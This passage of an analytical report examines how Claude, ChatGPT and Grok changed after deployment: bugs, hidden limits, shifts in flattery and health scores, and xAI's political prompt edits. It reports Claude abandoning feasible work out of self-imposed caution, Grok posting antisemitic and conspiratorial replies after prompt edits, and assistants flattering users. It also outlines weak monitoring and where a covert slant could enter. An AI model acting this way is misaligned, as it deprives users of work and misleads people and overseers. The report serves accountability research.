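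| Software sometimes dropped the likeliest next word | 25 or 26 August (the postmortem gives both) | Some to Haiku 3.5, and possibly to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |

The first fault sent some requests with short inputs to servers configured for an upcoming version of Sonnet 4 that could accept very long inputs. Such errors remained rare for more than three weeks. Then, on 29 August, a routine change to how engineers spread requests across servers unintentionally sent many more to the wrong ones. The 16% figure is the peak for a single hour, so the average over the month was much lower.

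The second fault, a misconfiguration, was the easiest to recognise. It occasionally gave a high probability to characters that should have been very unlikely, so a person who asked a question in English might find a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer.

The third fault was the hardest to diagnose. A model writes by calculating a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of one) and choosing at random from the most likely ones. To find those quickly, Anthropic's software used an approximation that sometimes returned completely wrong results. A workaround added in December 2024 for a related problem had been hiding this error. In August, engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the original problem. After that, the same prompt could succeed on one request and fail on the next, and turning on debugging tools could change the result.

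### Why Claude's faults took weeks to trace

Anthropic says users began reporting worse answers in early August. It could not distinguish these reports from the usual complaints, and opened an investigation only late in the month. By 9 September, when Willison quoted its status page, Anthropic had publicly acknowledged the faults in Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5, five weeks after the first one began. Altman had acknowledged the problem with GPT‑4o in about a day.

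Much of the difference arises because only a small share of requests were misrouted. Suppose, as a made-up example, that 10% of normal answers and 30% of misrouted answers are bad. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the overall share of bad answers rises from 10% to 10.16%. Even in the worst hour, it would have reached only 13.2%.

The faults also affected users unevenly. About 30% of those who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during the misrouting had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Follow-up messages tended to return to the same server, so one programmer could get a string of poor answers while a colleague saw nothing wrong. Claude users' accounts therefore contradicted one another, whereas ChatGPT users had shared matching examples in April and August. Readers could reasonably attribute the complaints about Claude to bad luck or bad prompts.

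Anthropic's own checks did little better. The company used benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and tried changes on small groups first. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a test that scores only the finished answer can miss the damage. Privacy rules that most users would want also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. Complaints spiked on 29 August, but staff did not immediately connect them with that day's server change because it was routine.

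Comparing platforms might have exposed the problem sooner. Misrouting never affected more than 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and was almost absent on Google's, and the stray characters did not appear on either service. An outsider could have sent the same prompts to Claude through Anthropic and Google and compared the responses, but they would first have needed a reason to suspect the servers.

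Some users had suspected Anthropic of deliberately reducing quality at busy times to save money. The company replied that it never reduces quality because of "demand, time of day, or server load". Its detailed and rather embarrassing explanation makes that denial credible, though outsiders cannot check it. Anthropic promised to use more sensitive evaluations and to run them continuously on the systems that serve users.

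### The faults of spring 2026

Seven months later Anthropic published another postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which again described three separate problems. These affected Claude Code and related products but not the API.

On 4 March 2026 Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium for two models, because long waits were making the program appear frozen. It notified users within the program, and they soon reported that Claude seemed less intelligent. Anthropic first made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the medium default. It restored the high default on 7 April, after 34 days. The delay came from Anthropic's judgement that the gain in speed was worth the loss of quality.

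The next problem was a bug introduced on 26 March. The software was supposed to clear Claude's earlier reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but it kept clearing it at every turn. Claude therefore continued working without the record of why it had made its earlier choices. The faulty code passed human and automated review and several kinds of testing, and two unrelated changes hid the bug from staff who tried to reproduce it. Anthropic fixed it on 10 April.

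Outsiders had better evidence this time, because Claude Code keeps records of its sessions. According to InfoQ (2026), Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 session files and found that Claude had become more likely to edit code straight away instead of researching the problem first. The postmortem does not confirm all her claims, but the symptoms it describes closely match those she found. Few people who use a chat app for advice keep records they could analyse in this way.

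The last of the three came from the system prompt. On 16 April Anthropic added an instruction to keep Claude's final answers to 100 words unless a task needed more, and its comments between steps to 25. The instruction made Claude worse at programming, but several weeks of internal tests before release had shown no harm. Engineers later removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed that the instruction reduced performance by 3%, and they withdrew it on 20 April.

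### Hidden limits in Fable 5

In the April postmortem, Anthropic wrote that it never intentionally degrades its models. Yet in June 2026 it secretly limited its new model Fable 5's help with developing advanced language models for the first two days after launch. Users saw no warning, and the system did not pass their requests to another model, according to iXBT's *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* (2026). The possible methods included altering the user's prompt and steering the model's internal workings. Anthropic estimates that the limits affected about 0.03% of traffic and fewer than 0.1% of organisations. It ended the practice on 10 June and now shows a message when it blocks a request.

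That share is less than a twentieth of the 0.8% at which the 2025 misrouting began. It was also concentrated in a few subjects, so most users could have tested Fable 5 all day without encountering it.

In November, users accused Anthropic of training Claude to sabotage their work. Edwin Arbus, a company representative, denied it on 28 November, though he called the hidden limits of June a mistake. He suggested that Claude was sometimes abandoning tasks out of excessive caution, because it was too strict about following rules it had made up for itself. Anthropic's tests give this some support: a newer model, Mythos 5.2, left feasible programming work unfinished in 6% to 13% of medium and hard sessions, compared with 4% for Fable 5.1. But a user whose task stops halfway cannot tell whether the cause is caution, a bug or a hidden limit. Arbus asked those affected to send their session identifiers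 so that Anthropic could find the cause.

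## ChatGPT's documented updates of August to November 2026

Between August and November 2026, OpenAI announced four changes to the models behind ordinary ChatGPT conversations and published test results with each. After an April 2025 update made ChatGPT flatter users, the company had promised to announce even subtle changes and explain their known limitations. It largely did so for these four, but left out some of the most important figures.

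| Date in 2026 | Who received the change | New model |
|---|---|---|
| 6 August | Plus and Pro that day, Free and Go within the week | GPT‑5.6 Sol (Plus and Pro), GPT‑5.6 Luna (Free and Go) |
| 7 October | Paid plans that day, Free and Go from the next | GPT‑6 Sol (paid), GPT‑6 Luna (Free and Go) |
| 29 October | Free, Go and people who had not logged in | A revised GPT‑6 Luna |
| 23 November | Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise | GPT‑6.2 |

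### August: new models for a billion people

The August release replaced GPT‑5.5 Instant. ChatGPT had a billion weekly users by then, according to OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026). The company said the new Sol would give more focused answers and offer a correction when simply agreeing wasn't useful.

Work and Codex kept an earlier model that was also called GPT‑5.6 Sol, so a user who complains about "GPT‑5.6 Sol" could mean either of two models. OpenAI's system card (safety report) for the release, *GPT-5.6* (2026), distinguishes them as the July and August versions.

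The system card's results for Luna's accuracy are also less favourable than the announcement's. OpenAI announced that answers with at least one factual error were about 62% less common with Luna than with GPT‑5.5 Instant, but that figure came from financial, medical and legal questions. On the card's two other sets of questions, Luna's error rates fell by only about 30%. Sol's fell by roughly 60% on all three sets.

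The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT and restricts free users* objected that free users no longer had access to OpenAI's leading reasoning models. OpenAI replied that Luna was still better than the model it replaced. Luna scored higher than GPT‑5.5 Instant on all four of OpenAI's health tests, which supports that claim.

Sol did worse than GPT‑5.5 Instant in one safety test, breaking OpenAI's rules on self-harm more often in long simulated conversations with difficult users. The difference was statistically significant. OpenAI still released the model. It said it had seen no increase in undesirable answers about self-harm when it tried Sol on real users, and that it would investigate why the two results differed.

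This somewhat resembles April 2025, when OpenAI also went ahead after a good live trial despite an internal warning. This time it had better grounds. The simulated users were deliberately hard to handle, the live trial counted harmful answers as well as popular ones, and the company published the conflict. But live trials are poor at detecting rare harms. Suppose, for illustration, that the old model gives a dangerous answer once in 100,000 conversations and the new one is 50% worse. In a trial with a million conversations for each model, OpenAI would expect 10 dangerous answers from the old model and 15 from the new one, but chance alone often produces a gap that large.

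### October: GPT‑6

OpenAI released GPT‑6 Sol and Luna in Work, Codex and the API in September, two weeks before they reached ordinary chats, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6 Sol and Luna arrive with 50% lower API prices* (2026). This gave the company some early experience with the models, though mostly from programming and office work. People ask for different things in a chat, and the October release changed how the models answered there.

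The main new feature was Intelligent UI. OpenAI trained GPT‑6 to decide whether to answer with text, charts, buttons, forms or a mixture, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-6 To All ChatGPT Users*. This gives an assistant new ways to slant an answer. If it compares two parties' tax plans in a table, for example, its choice of rows can favour one party even if every entry is accurate and neutrally worded.

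### The revision of 29 October

Three weeks later OpenAI revised GPT‑6 Luna to give shorter answers with less flattery. Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?* gives the example of dropping the "Excellent question!" that used to begin many answers. The change applied to the Free and Go plans and to people who used ChatGPT without logging in. Plus and Pro subscribers kept their main model and got the revised Luna only after using up their allowance of GPT‑6 messages.

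OpenAI published an addendum to Luna's system card the same day. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026), it showed that the revised model made more factual errors than the version of 7 October on all six of the company's measures, though fewer than GPT‑5.6 Luna had made in August. OpenAI gave these error rates only in a chart, without exact figures.

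The six measures are probably the ones in the August card, where OpenAI used three sets of questions and counted errors in two ways: the share of individual claims that were wrong, and the share of answers with at least one wrong claim. If so, the increase is more worrying than it looks, because Luna's share of answers with an error rose even though shorter answers should have lowered it. For example, if 2% of claims are wrong and each answer contains 20 claims, about 33% of answers will contain an error. If the answers become 12% shorter and lose claims in proportion, that share should fall to about 30% even if the model is no more accurate.

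Mean answer length on HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health questions, fell from 3,361 to 2,970 characters, or about 12%. The HealthBench score fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100. OpenAI adjusts these scores for length, since a longer answer has more chances to earn points. In August it deducted 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. If it used the same rule in October, the score before adjustment fell by about 4.5 points, from about 58.5 to 54.0. The adjustment then offset about half of that fall because the answers were shorter.

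The revised model also did worse on MentalHealthBench, which tests how a model handles mental health situations. Its score fell from 51.73 to 48.68. The addendum gives a standard error of about 0.97 for the new score, which means that repeated tests would typically differ by about that much through chance. If the old score had the same error and the two errors were independent, the fall in standard errors is

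$$\frac{51.73-48.68}{\sqrt{0.97^2+0.97^2}}\approx\frac{3.05}{1.37}\approx 2.2$$

If the two versions were equally good, a difference this large in either direction would occur about once in 40 comparisons. The evidence is probably somewhat stronger than that, because both versions presumably answered the same questions and a hard set would have lowered both scores. If the correlation between the errors were 0.5, the fall would be about 3.1 standard errors.

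None of these falls is dramatic. They look larger beside the models that free users had before.

| Health test, adjusted for length | GPT‑5.5 Instant, before August | GPT‑5.6 Luna, August | GPT‑6 Luna, 7 October | GPT‑6 Luna, 29 October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 51.4 | 53.3 | 50.4 | 48.2 |
| HealthBench Hard | 22.9 | 28.7 | 27.2 | 22.8 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 94.7 | 94.8 | 95.0 | 93.3 |
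| HealthBench Professional | 38.4 | 44.1 | 48.2 | 47.4 |

By the end of October, the free model scored lower than GPT‑5.5 Instant on three of the four tests, though it was much better on the questions meant for clinicians. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI changes its graders and test settings and warns against comparing safety scores across system cards. Still, two successive updates each lowered the main HealthBench score by two or three points, and someone who compared each version only with the previous one could easily dismiss both drops as small.

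GPT‑5.6 Luna's HealthBench answers averaged 1,567 characters in August. If OpenAI measured length the same way in October, GPT‑6 Luna's answers were more than twice as long, and the "shorter" answers of 29 October were still nearly twice as long as August's.

OpenAI did not publish a measure of flattery. According to the specialist site Mixed, cited by Infobae, the release note contained no sample conversations and no comparative results on the change in tone. The public therefore knows some of what the revision made worse but has no figure for its main benefit. Less flattery may well be worth a few points on a health test, given what happened in 2025, but nobody outside the company can weigh one against the other. The lower score is not evidence that flattery made Luna more accurate, because OpenAI changed length and tone together, and shorter answers leave out details that earn marks.

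### GPT‑6.2 and the other side's arguments

OpenAI released GPT‑6.2 Sol in Work, Codex and the API on 17 November. Six days later it began giving paying users GPT‑6.2, a version adapted for everyday conversation. These users could still choose GPT‑6 from the menu, according to Mynavi News' *ChatGPTに「GPT-6.2」が登場。画像理解やWeb検索、複雑な指示への追従性を強化* (2026). Free and Go users stayed on GPT‑6 Luna, and OpenAI gave no date for moving them, as RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI запускает GPT-6.2* reported.

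The new model was better at most of what OpenAI measured. It met every requirement of difficult, many-part requests 78.1% of the time, up from 62.5% for GPT‑6, and its score for understanding images rose from 47.4% to 71.7%. It also made far fewer factual errors on questions where users had previously caught ChatGPT making a mistake. Its error rates on other factual questions, including medical, legal and financial ones, were about the same as before.

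Another result is more relevant to slant. OpenAI allows users to ask its models to set aside some of their default rules of behaviour. Clubic's *ChatGPT passe à GPT-6.2* reports that GPT‑6.2 complied with such requests in 48.6% of tests, down from 60.6% for GPT‑6. When a user asks it to argue for one view on a controversial subject, the new model is more likely to add opposing arguments, even if the exercise doesn't call for them.

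OpenAI changed how ChatGPT handles contested questions for tens of millions of paying users in one release. Many people would welcome the change. A reader who hears both sides is probably harder to mislead, though a student preparing for a debate may find the extra arguments a nuisance. The change isn't a slant if the model treats all views alike, but it would be one if the model added objections to essays for stricter immigration rules more often than to essays for looser ones. An outsider could check this by requesting matched pairs of essays and counting the objections, and could compare the results with GPT‑6 while it remains in the menu.

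GPT‑6.2's test results for teenagers also revealed a weakness in GPT‑6, which had been the main model for subscribers since 7 October. In August OpenAI had begun publishing separate tests of how its models treat users under 18. In difficult conversations about emotional dependence on AI, GPT‑6.2 followed the rules for minors 94.3% of the time, compared with 77.1% for GPT‑6. On eating disorders, the figures were 92.9% and 77.2%. These tests use unusually hard cases, so they don't show how often a typical teenager would get a bad answer. Teenagers on the Free plan did not get the improvement, because GPT‑6.2 was not available on that plan.

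### Merging Chat and Work

In November OpenAI also began combining Chat and Work in one interface with a shared usage allowance. It started with a limited group of Pro subscribers, after emailing users, and planned to extend the shared allowance to more people in December, according to Mint's *ChatGPT users may hit limits faster as OpenAI combines Chat and Work* (2026). Some subscribers complained that they would lose access to the advanced models sooner. OpenAI conceded that the heaviest users might, but said the Instant model would remain unlimited.

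The merger therefore affects answers indirectly. A subscriber who uses ChatGPT for a long work task in the morning may find that only Instant is available for a question in the evening, and so get a different model's answer even though no weights or system prompt have changed.

OpenAI introduced the shared allowance more cautiously than GPT‑6. It planned to roll out the allowance over weeks, starting with a small group, whereas GPT‑6 began reaching Free users a day after subscribers. A day is long enough to notice that a model is broken or absurdly flattering, but hardly enough to find a small change in how it handles political questions.

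### Better disclosure than in 2025

OpenAI now publishes its test results much sooner. On 3 October 2025 it changed ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress, but it did not publish the results until 27 October, in *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). For the Luna revision a year later, it published the addendum on the day of the release. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page shows that this addendum had a date in its title, so readers could tell which version of GPT‑6 Luna the figures described.

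OpenAI also records corrections in its change log. On 22 September 2026 it revised GPT‑6 Astra's HealthBench scores because it had run the original tests with the wrong configuration. Without the dated entry, a reader who saw the new scores might have thought the model itself had changed. The correction also shows that the published results, which are OpenAI's own, can be wrong.

OpenAI announced in November that it would remove GPT‑5.6 Sol from ChatGPT on 23 December, according to KultureGeek's *GPT-6.2 devient disponible dans ChatGPT après Work et Codex*. That gave users about a month's notice, twice what they had before GPT‑4o was removed.

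Researchers still lack good access to the versions that most people use. OpenAI's list of changes to the chat-latest alias has no entry for 29 October, so the alias apparently did not change with the Luna revision. Anyone who wanted to compare the old and new free models needed answers saved from the app before the revision, which OpenAI announced on the day it took effect.

Release notes also cannot establish that there were no silent updates. They are good evidence that OpenAI announced the listed changes, including one as modest as a shift in tone, but they omit any change the company chose not to announce or did not know it had made.

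### A new Model Spec

OpenAI rewrote its rulebook, the Model Spec, in the same month as the Luna revision. Tom's Guide dates the new version only to "the same day", just after mentioning a lawsuit of 14 October. The phrase most naturally refers to that date, but it could mean 29 October, the date of the update that the article is mainly about.

The new text sets out five central values: fidelity to what people intend, limiting harm, honesty and transparency, human autonomy, and attention to each person's circumstances. OpenAI removed most of the detailed instructions on style and now wants the model's tone to suit each user's preferences. It also now calls the model "GPT" instead of "the assistant".

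This makes it harder to check OpenAI's 2025 promise to test more rigorously whether its models follow the Model Spec. Outsiders can test whether a model follows a specific style rule, but under the new approach two people can receive very different tones and both may be what OpenAI intended. Some users also prefer to be flattered, so a model that adapts its tone to them still needs a firm limit on how far it adapts.

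### OpenAI's test for political bias

None of the test results above shows whether an update moved ChatGPT's answers to the left or right. The August card covers safety, resistance to misuse, health and factual accuracy but has no test of political slant. The sections on those subjects in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) have no heading for such a test either. OpenAI published the addendum on 26 October for a model called GPT‑6.1 Terra.

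OpenAI has at least the beginnings of a suitable test. In October 2025 it published *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*, which describes about 500 questions on 100 topics. Their wording ranges from neutral to emotionally charged and covers both liberal and conservative points of view. Another model grades the answers for five faults: stating political opinions as the assistant's own, covering one side more fully than the other, inflaming the user's view, dismissing it, and refusing to engage without good reason.

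OpenAI found that its GPT‑5 models showed about 30% less bias on this test than their predecessors. The models stayed close to objective on neutral questions and did worse on charged ones. The company also applied the method to a sample of real conversations and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers showed any sign of political bias.

The rate of bias among political answers could be much higher than that last figure, because most conversations have nothing to do with politics. If one answer in 100 is political, a rate of 0.01% across all answers would allow for bias in up to 1% of the political ones. The estimate also depends on a grader noticing bias in a single answer, where a slight slant may not show.

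An overall bias score also measures the size of the faults but not their political direction. Suppose an update makes a model inflame liberal users less often and conservative users more often, by equal amounts. The average score stays the same, although the model now treats the two groups differently. Separate results for matched liberal and conservative questions would show the change. OpenAI could publish these results from before and after each update, as it already does for health.

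## Grok's political prompt changes in 2025

xAI, Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company, makes an assistant called Grok. People can use it privately in an app, but it also has an account on X, the social network Musk owns, where it answers in public. In February, May and July 2025, changes to Grok's instructions affected its political answers so conspicuously that xAI had to reverse them. Over the same months xAI deliberately made other edits that also shifted Grok's political answers, and these caused much less alarm.

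### February: sources critical of Musk and Trump

Within days of its release, Grok 3 named Donald Trump first when users asked who in the United States deserved the death penalty, and called Elon Musk the biggest spreader of misinformation. xAI stopped the death penalty answers by adding an instruction to the system prompt, according to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025).

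Soon afterwards, an X user known as Wyatt Walls published screenshots of the prompt, which VentureBeat reproduced. They showed another instruction, to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Someone who read only the answer would have seen that it was based on real sources, with no sign that Grok had left others out.

Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed the instruction on 23 February and said the company had removed it once people pointed it out. It had been in Grok 3 for at most a week, because the model was no older than that. Babuschkin said an employee had made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). He added that the employee had come from OpenAI and that Musk "was not involved at any point". According to The Decoder,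 reviewers reportedly also missed the edit before a larger update, which would mean the employee was not solely at fault. xAI did not name the employee, and the company's statements are the only evidence of who made the change and whether Musk knew.

Babuschkin said he was glad that xAI kept its prompts open, though the prompt contained an instruction never to display it. He described this instruction as a precaution against the prompt's text appearing in answers by accident.

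Grok's answers about Musk and Trump softened even though xAI said the prompt had not changed. By 13 April, Grok 2 and Grok 3 both declined to name the biggest spreader of misinformation on X. The Decoder, which reported xAI's statement in *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), suspected that the company was controlling the answers in some other way. Both models changed in the same way, so the cause may have been something they shared, such as how they used search results, but outsiders could not tell. Babuschkin replied "Good point" when someone asked xAI to disclose its other methods too.

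### May: "white genocide" in unrelated replies

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, somebody changed the prompt for Grok's account on X. For several hours, Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a conspiracy theory about the killing of white farmers. Users had asked it about other things, including HBO's name changes and a wrestling match, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. When they objected, Grok apologised and then returned to the subject.

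New York Times reporter Aric Toler was the first to document the behaviour, and CNBC and Gizmodo confirmed it. Grok seemed normal again by the next day, according to *Grok's Fixation on South Africa*. xAI then said that an "unauthorized modification" had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and that whoever made the change had circumvented its review process.

xAI did not identify the person who made the edit or publish its wording. According to Grok's replies to users, its instructions were to accept the "white genocide" narrative as real and to reflect it even in answers to unrelated questions. This matches Grok's behaviour, but models can generate false descriptions of their own prompts.

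Many people suspected Musk of ordering the change. On 13 May he had shared a post claiming that each of the white crosses along a South African road stood for a murdered white farmer. When X users asked Grok whether this was true, it replied that the crosses commemorated farmers of every race. Gizmodo also suspects Musk in *Elon Musk’s xAI Says ‘Unauthorized Modification’ Made Grok Spout White Genocide*, but concedes that it has no proof and that employees may have acted to please him. That second possibility is compatible with xAI's account, since an employee could break company rules to please Musk.

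The edit may also have had an unintended effect on Grok's answers about the Holocaust. On 15 May, Grok questioned whether six million Jews had died and suggested that the number might have been manipulated for political reasons. According to *Grok's Fixation on South Africa*, xAI later blamed the same unauthorised change. If so, xAI had not fully undone the edit by 15 May. The Decoder suggests that a general instruction to distrust "mainstream narratives" carried over from South Africa to the Holocaust.

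### July: sixteen hours of antisemitic replies

The July incident followed deliberate edits by xAI. In June, Grok had said that right-wing violence in the United States tended to be deadlier than left-wing violence. Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. By 6 July, the prompt called for "politically incorrect" answers, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. On the morning of 8 July, Fortune (2025) reported that users were noticing its answers shifting to the right. Grok had told one user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental" and cited the conservative Heritage Foundation.

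The same day, Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted antisemitic remarks, sometimes without provocation. In its statement of 11 July, quoted at length in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI blamed an update to "an upstream code path" at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, which had accidentally brought old instructions back into use. By experimenting with the text, xAI's staff traced the behaviour to a few lines. These included a description of Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct" and instructions to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and keep its replies engaging. The lines led Grok to echo extremist posts in the same thread.

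xAI's timing is plausible. Sixteen hours after 11 p.m. is about 3 p.m. on 8 July. Shortly after 6 p.m. Pacific time that day, Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) reported that the company was taking down the posts.

The cause is harder to check, because outsiders have only xAI's description of its code and experiments. xAI's explanation also omits the "politically incorrect" instruction it had deliberately added. The Decoder links the outburst to that instruction and says xAI temporarily withdrew it afterwards. Both explanations may be partly right, since the old line and the new one encouraged much the same behaviour.

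Musk gave his own explanation on 9 July, saying Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which cannot account for the unprovoked replies. Three days later he wrote that he had spent several hours trying to fix the problem through the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level" (quoted in Maginative, 2025). By his own account, the company's owner was personally working on a live assistant's instructions. xAI did not blame a rogue employee this time.

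### Did xAI's remedies work?

After the May incident, xAI promised to publish its system prompts on GitHub. It also said it would add checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review, and set up a round-the-clock team to catch bad answers that automated systems missed. The July update came less than two months later.

The monitoring worked poorly in July. xAI says it noticed the replies on the morning of 8 July, after the update had been running overnight. Grok may not have posted anything shocking before that morning, but xAI still took at least three hours after noticing the replies to disable the bot. The May change had lasted only a few hours in total. The extra review also failed to prevent the July failure. xAI did not say that anyone had evaded the review, so either reviewers missed the fault or the process did not cover that part of the code.

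Publishing the prompts has been more useful, at least for people who want to know what xAI changed. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) reproduces edits from one week in July 2025. In an edit dated 12 July, xAI told Grok not to base its responses on "any stated beliefs of past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI". xAI probably added this because the new Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering. In a test described by SpaceDaily, Grok studied polls and then Musk's posts when considering the New York mayoral election, and warned that one candidate's proposals "could conflict with Elon's vision". The news agency AFP found that Grok looked up Musk's opinions only for certain questions.

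Outside researchers have also used the prompts. *Don't Change My View* (2025) used Grok 4's deployed prompt as the neutral baseline for an audit of ideological bias. That prompt allowed Grok to ignore a user's demand for a partisan answer and pursue a "truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint" instead.

A published prompt may not include everything the model receives. In October 2026 Convovo, a research and design studio, found that every request to Grok's API carried about 1,240 extra tokens that researchers could neither see nor remove, according to UA.News' *Grok chose Republicans in 92% of responses, while GPT chose Democrats*. The hidden text may be harmless, such as instructions for using a search tool, but customers cannot check what it says.

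Another case tested monitoring around the turn of 2026, though it was not a political change and there is no sign that a rogue edit caused it. Users got Grok to produce sexualised images of real people, including children, without their consent, as Masnick and Bode describe on the site Techdirt. Many of the images were public, yet xAI acted only after widespread criticism. In January it said it had blocked such images, but Transformer's *The AI midterm races to watch* reported that easy workarounds remained.

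### Why nobody could miss the May change

PolitiFact explains that X users can ask for Grok's opinion by tagging its account in a post with a question such as "is this real?", and that Grok usually replies in a short public post. Because the replies were public, a reporter in May could read Grok's answers to strangers and see South Africa come up repeatedly. The replies were also off topic, so readers could tell that something was wrong without knowing anything about South Africa. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) gives the example of a baseball podcast that asked about a player's statistics and got them along with a monologue on South African farmers.

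If the same person had written an instruction that applied only to questions about South Africa in the private app, and one question in 500 there was about South Africa, the edit would have affected 0.2% of answers. Only the person who asked for an opinion on the subject would have seen each answer. Some would have disagreed with it, but people often disagree with an assistant about politics, so this might not have revealed the edit. The February instruction was similar because it affected only answers to questions about Musk and Trump. It was discovered because a user got hold of the prompt.

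### The New York Times test

In September 2025 the New York Times published an analysis of these less obvious changes. Its reporters used 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. They put them to Grok repeatedly through the API, using the system prompts that xAI had given the public version on X at different times. Some of the dated changes and answers, as reported by The Decoder, were these:

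| Version in 2025 | xAI's instruction | Example of an answer |
|---|---|---|
| 16 May | Earlier prompt | Would not say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016 |
| 6 July | Give "politically incorrect" answers | Associated the left with more violent incidents |
| 8 July | Probably the prompt without that instruction | Said there were "potentially infinite" genders |
| 11 July | Be more independent and don't blindly trust mainstream media | Said there were only two genders |
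| 15 July | "Politically incorrect" answers allowed again | None reported |

By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half the questions, especially those about government and the economy, according to the passage quoted by FlowingData (2025). About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. Along the way, the first update after the antisemitic replies pushed the answers sharply left, and xAI reversed this within days, according to heise's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"*.

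The counts alone are weak evidence of an overall move to the right. At least 21 of the 41 answers moved right and about 14 moved left. If 35 answers moved and each was equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would occur about three times in ten. The pattern by subject is more convincing, because random changes would probably not move economic answers one way and social answers the other.

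"Unprompted Grok", a version for businesses, runs without xAI's editorial instructions. On the same questions, its answers were much more neutral and similar to those of ChatGPT or Gemini. This is the test's best evidence about the cause, and it suggests that the prompts produced much of the slant in the public version. But xAI may not have intended every shift. Musk has often complained that Grok is too "woke", so he is unlikely to have wanted its answers on abortion and discrimination to move left.

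The reporters also reconstructed old versions of Grok from their prompts rather than using records of what users saw. Their method could not restore the surrounding posts that Grok reads on X, which xAI blamed for much of the July outburst. It could also miss any retraining xAI did between May and July. A count of questions does not show how far each answer moved, or whether readers would have found the new answers more persuasive.

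Even so, the test recorded changes that individual users would have struggled to notice. When one user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, it answered "misinformation and disinformation". According to New England Public Media (2025), Musk promised to "fix that by morning", and Grok's answer became "low fertility rates", a favourite concern of his. Because some people sincerely hold that view, a user who saw only the second answer would have had no reason to suspect a recent edit.

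xAI has also tried to influence Grok's politics through training, which leaves no trace in a published prompt. Musk publicly asked X users for "divisive facts" to train it on, as *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) records. Internal documents seen by Business Insider advised the people who label xAI's training data to mark examples of "woke ideology", according to *Grok's Fixation on South Africa*.

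### Grok's slant in 2026

Later tests gave conflicting results on which way Grok leans. In June 2026 the Washington Post asked it about contested political issues. Grok gave only left-leaning arguments in 40% of its answers, only right-leaning ones in 33% and both in 27%, according to Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*. That made it one of the more balanced models in the test. Four months later, Convovo required models to name a candidate in nearly 500 American election races. Grok 4.7 chose Republicans in 92% of its answers and OpenAI's GPT‑6.1 Sol chose Democrats in 97%, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races*. The consumer apps declined to answer the same question.

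Much of Grok's preference in the Convovo test seems to have come from its web searches. When the researchers turned off search and repeated 30 of the races, Grok made no choice in 27 and picked Democrats in the other three. With search on, it often cited conservative sources, including a Christian voter guide in 39% of its answers. The February 2025 instruction had also interfered with Grok's choice of sources.

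A model's political slant can also change for one group of users while the average barely changes. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) compared Grok 3 in February 2026 with Grok 4.3 in July. In scripted conversations, a simulated user revealed a view on abortion and then asked whether it should be legal. Answers were scored from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). When Grok 3 took a position, its answers averaged 9.2 with strongly liberal users and 1.9 with moderately conservative ones, so it largely agreed with both. Grok 4.3's answers to strongly liberal users averaged between 3.9 and 4.7, but it still agreed with strongly conservative users, averaging 0.83.

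Both versions often refused to take a side. If refusals count as 5, the overall averages were 5.10 and 4.72, a small difference. Timoneda could not determine whether xAI had intended the change. The scores for Grok 3 also rest on fairly few answers, and nobody can collect more because that version is no longer available.

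## Who could secretly alter a deployed assistant

Outsiders could not tell whether xAI had meant to change Grok's answers on abortion. How easily someone could make such a change in secret depends on which parts of the assistant they can access and how many colleagues would notice.

### Where a slant could enter

AI companies publish little about their internal permissions, so this comparison is partly a judgement based on how assistants work and on the cases of 2025 and 2026.

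| Entry point | Access needed | Who would probably see it | How long it would last | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Permission to edit and release a short text | Any colleague who opens the file, and users if the text leaks | Until someone replaces it; Grok's unauthorised edits lasted between hours and about a week | Restore the old text, within minutes |
| Search sources | Control over which sites the assistant reads or ranks highly | The search team | Until the rankings change | Quick, once someone has found the cause |
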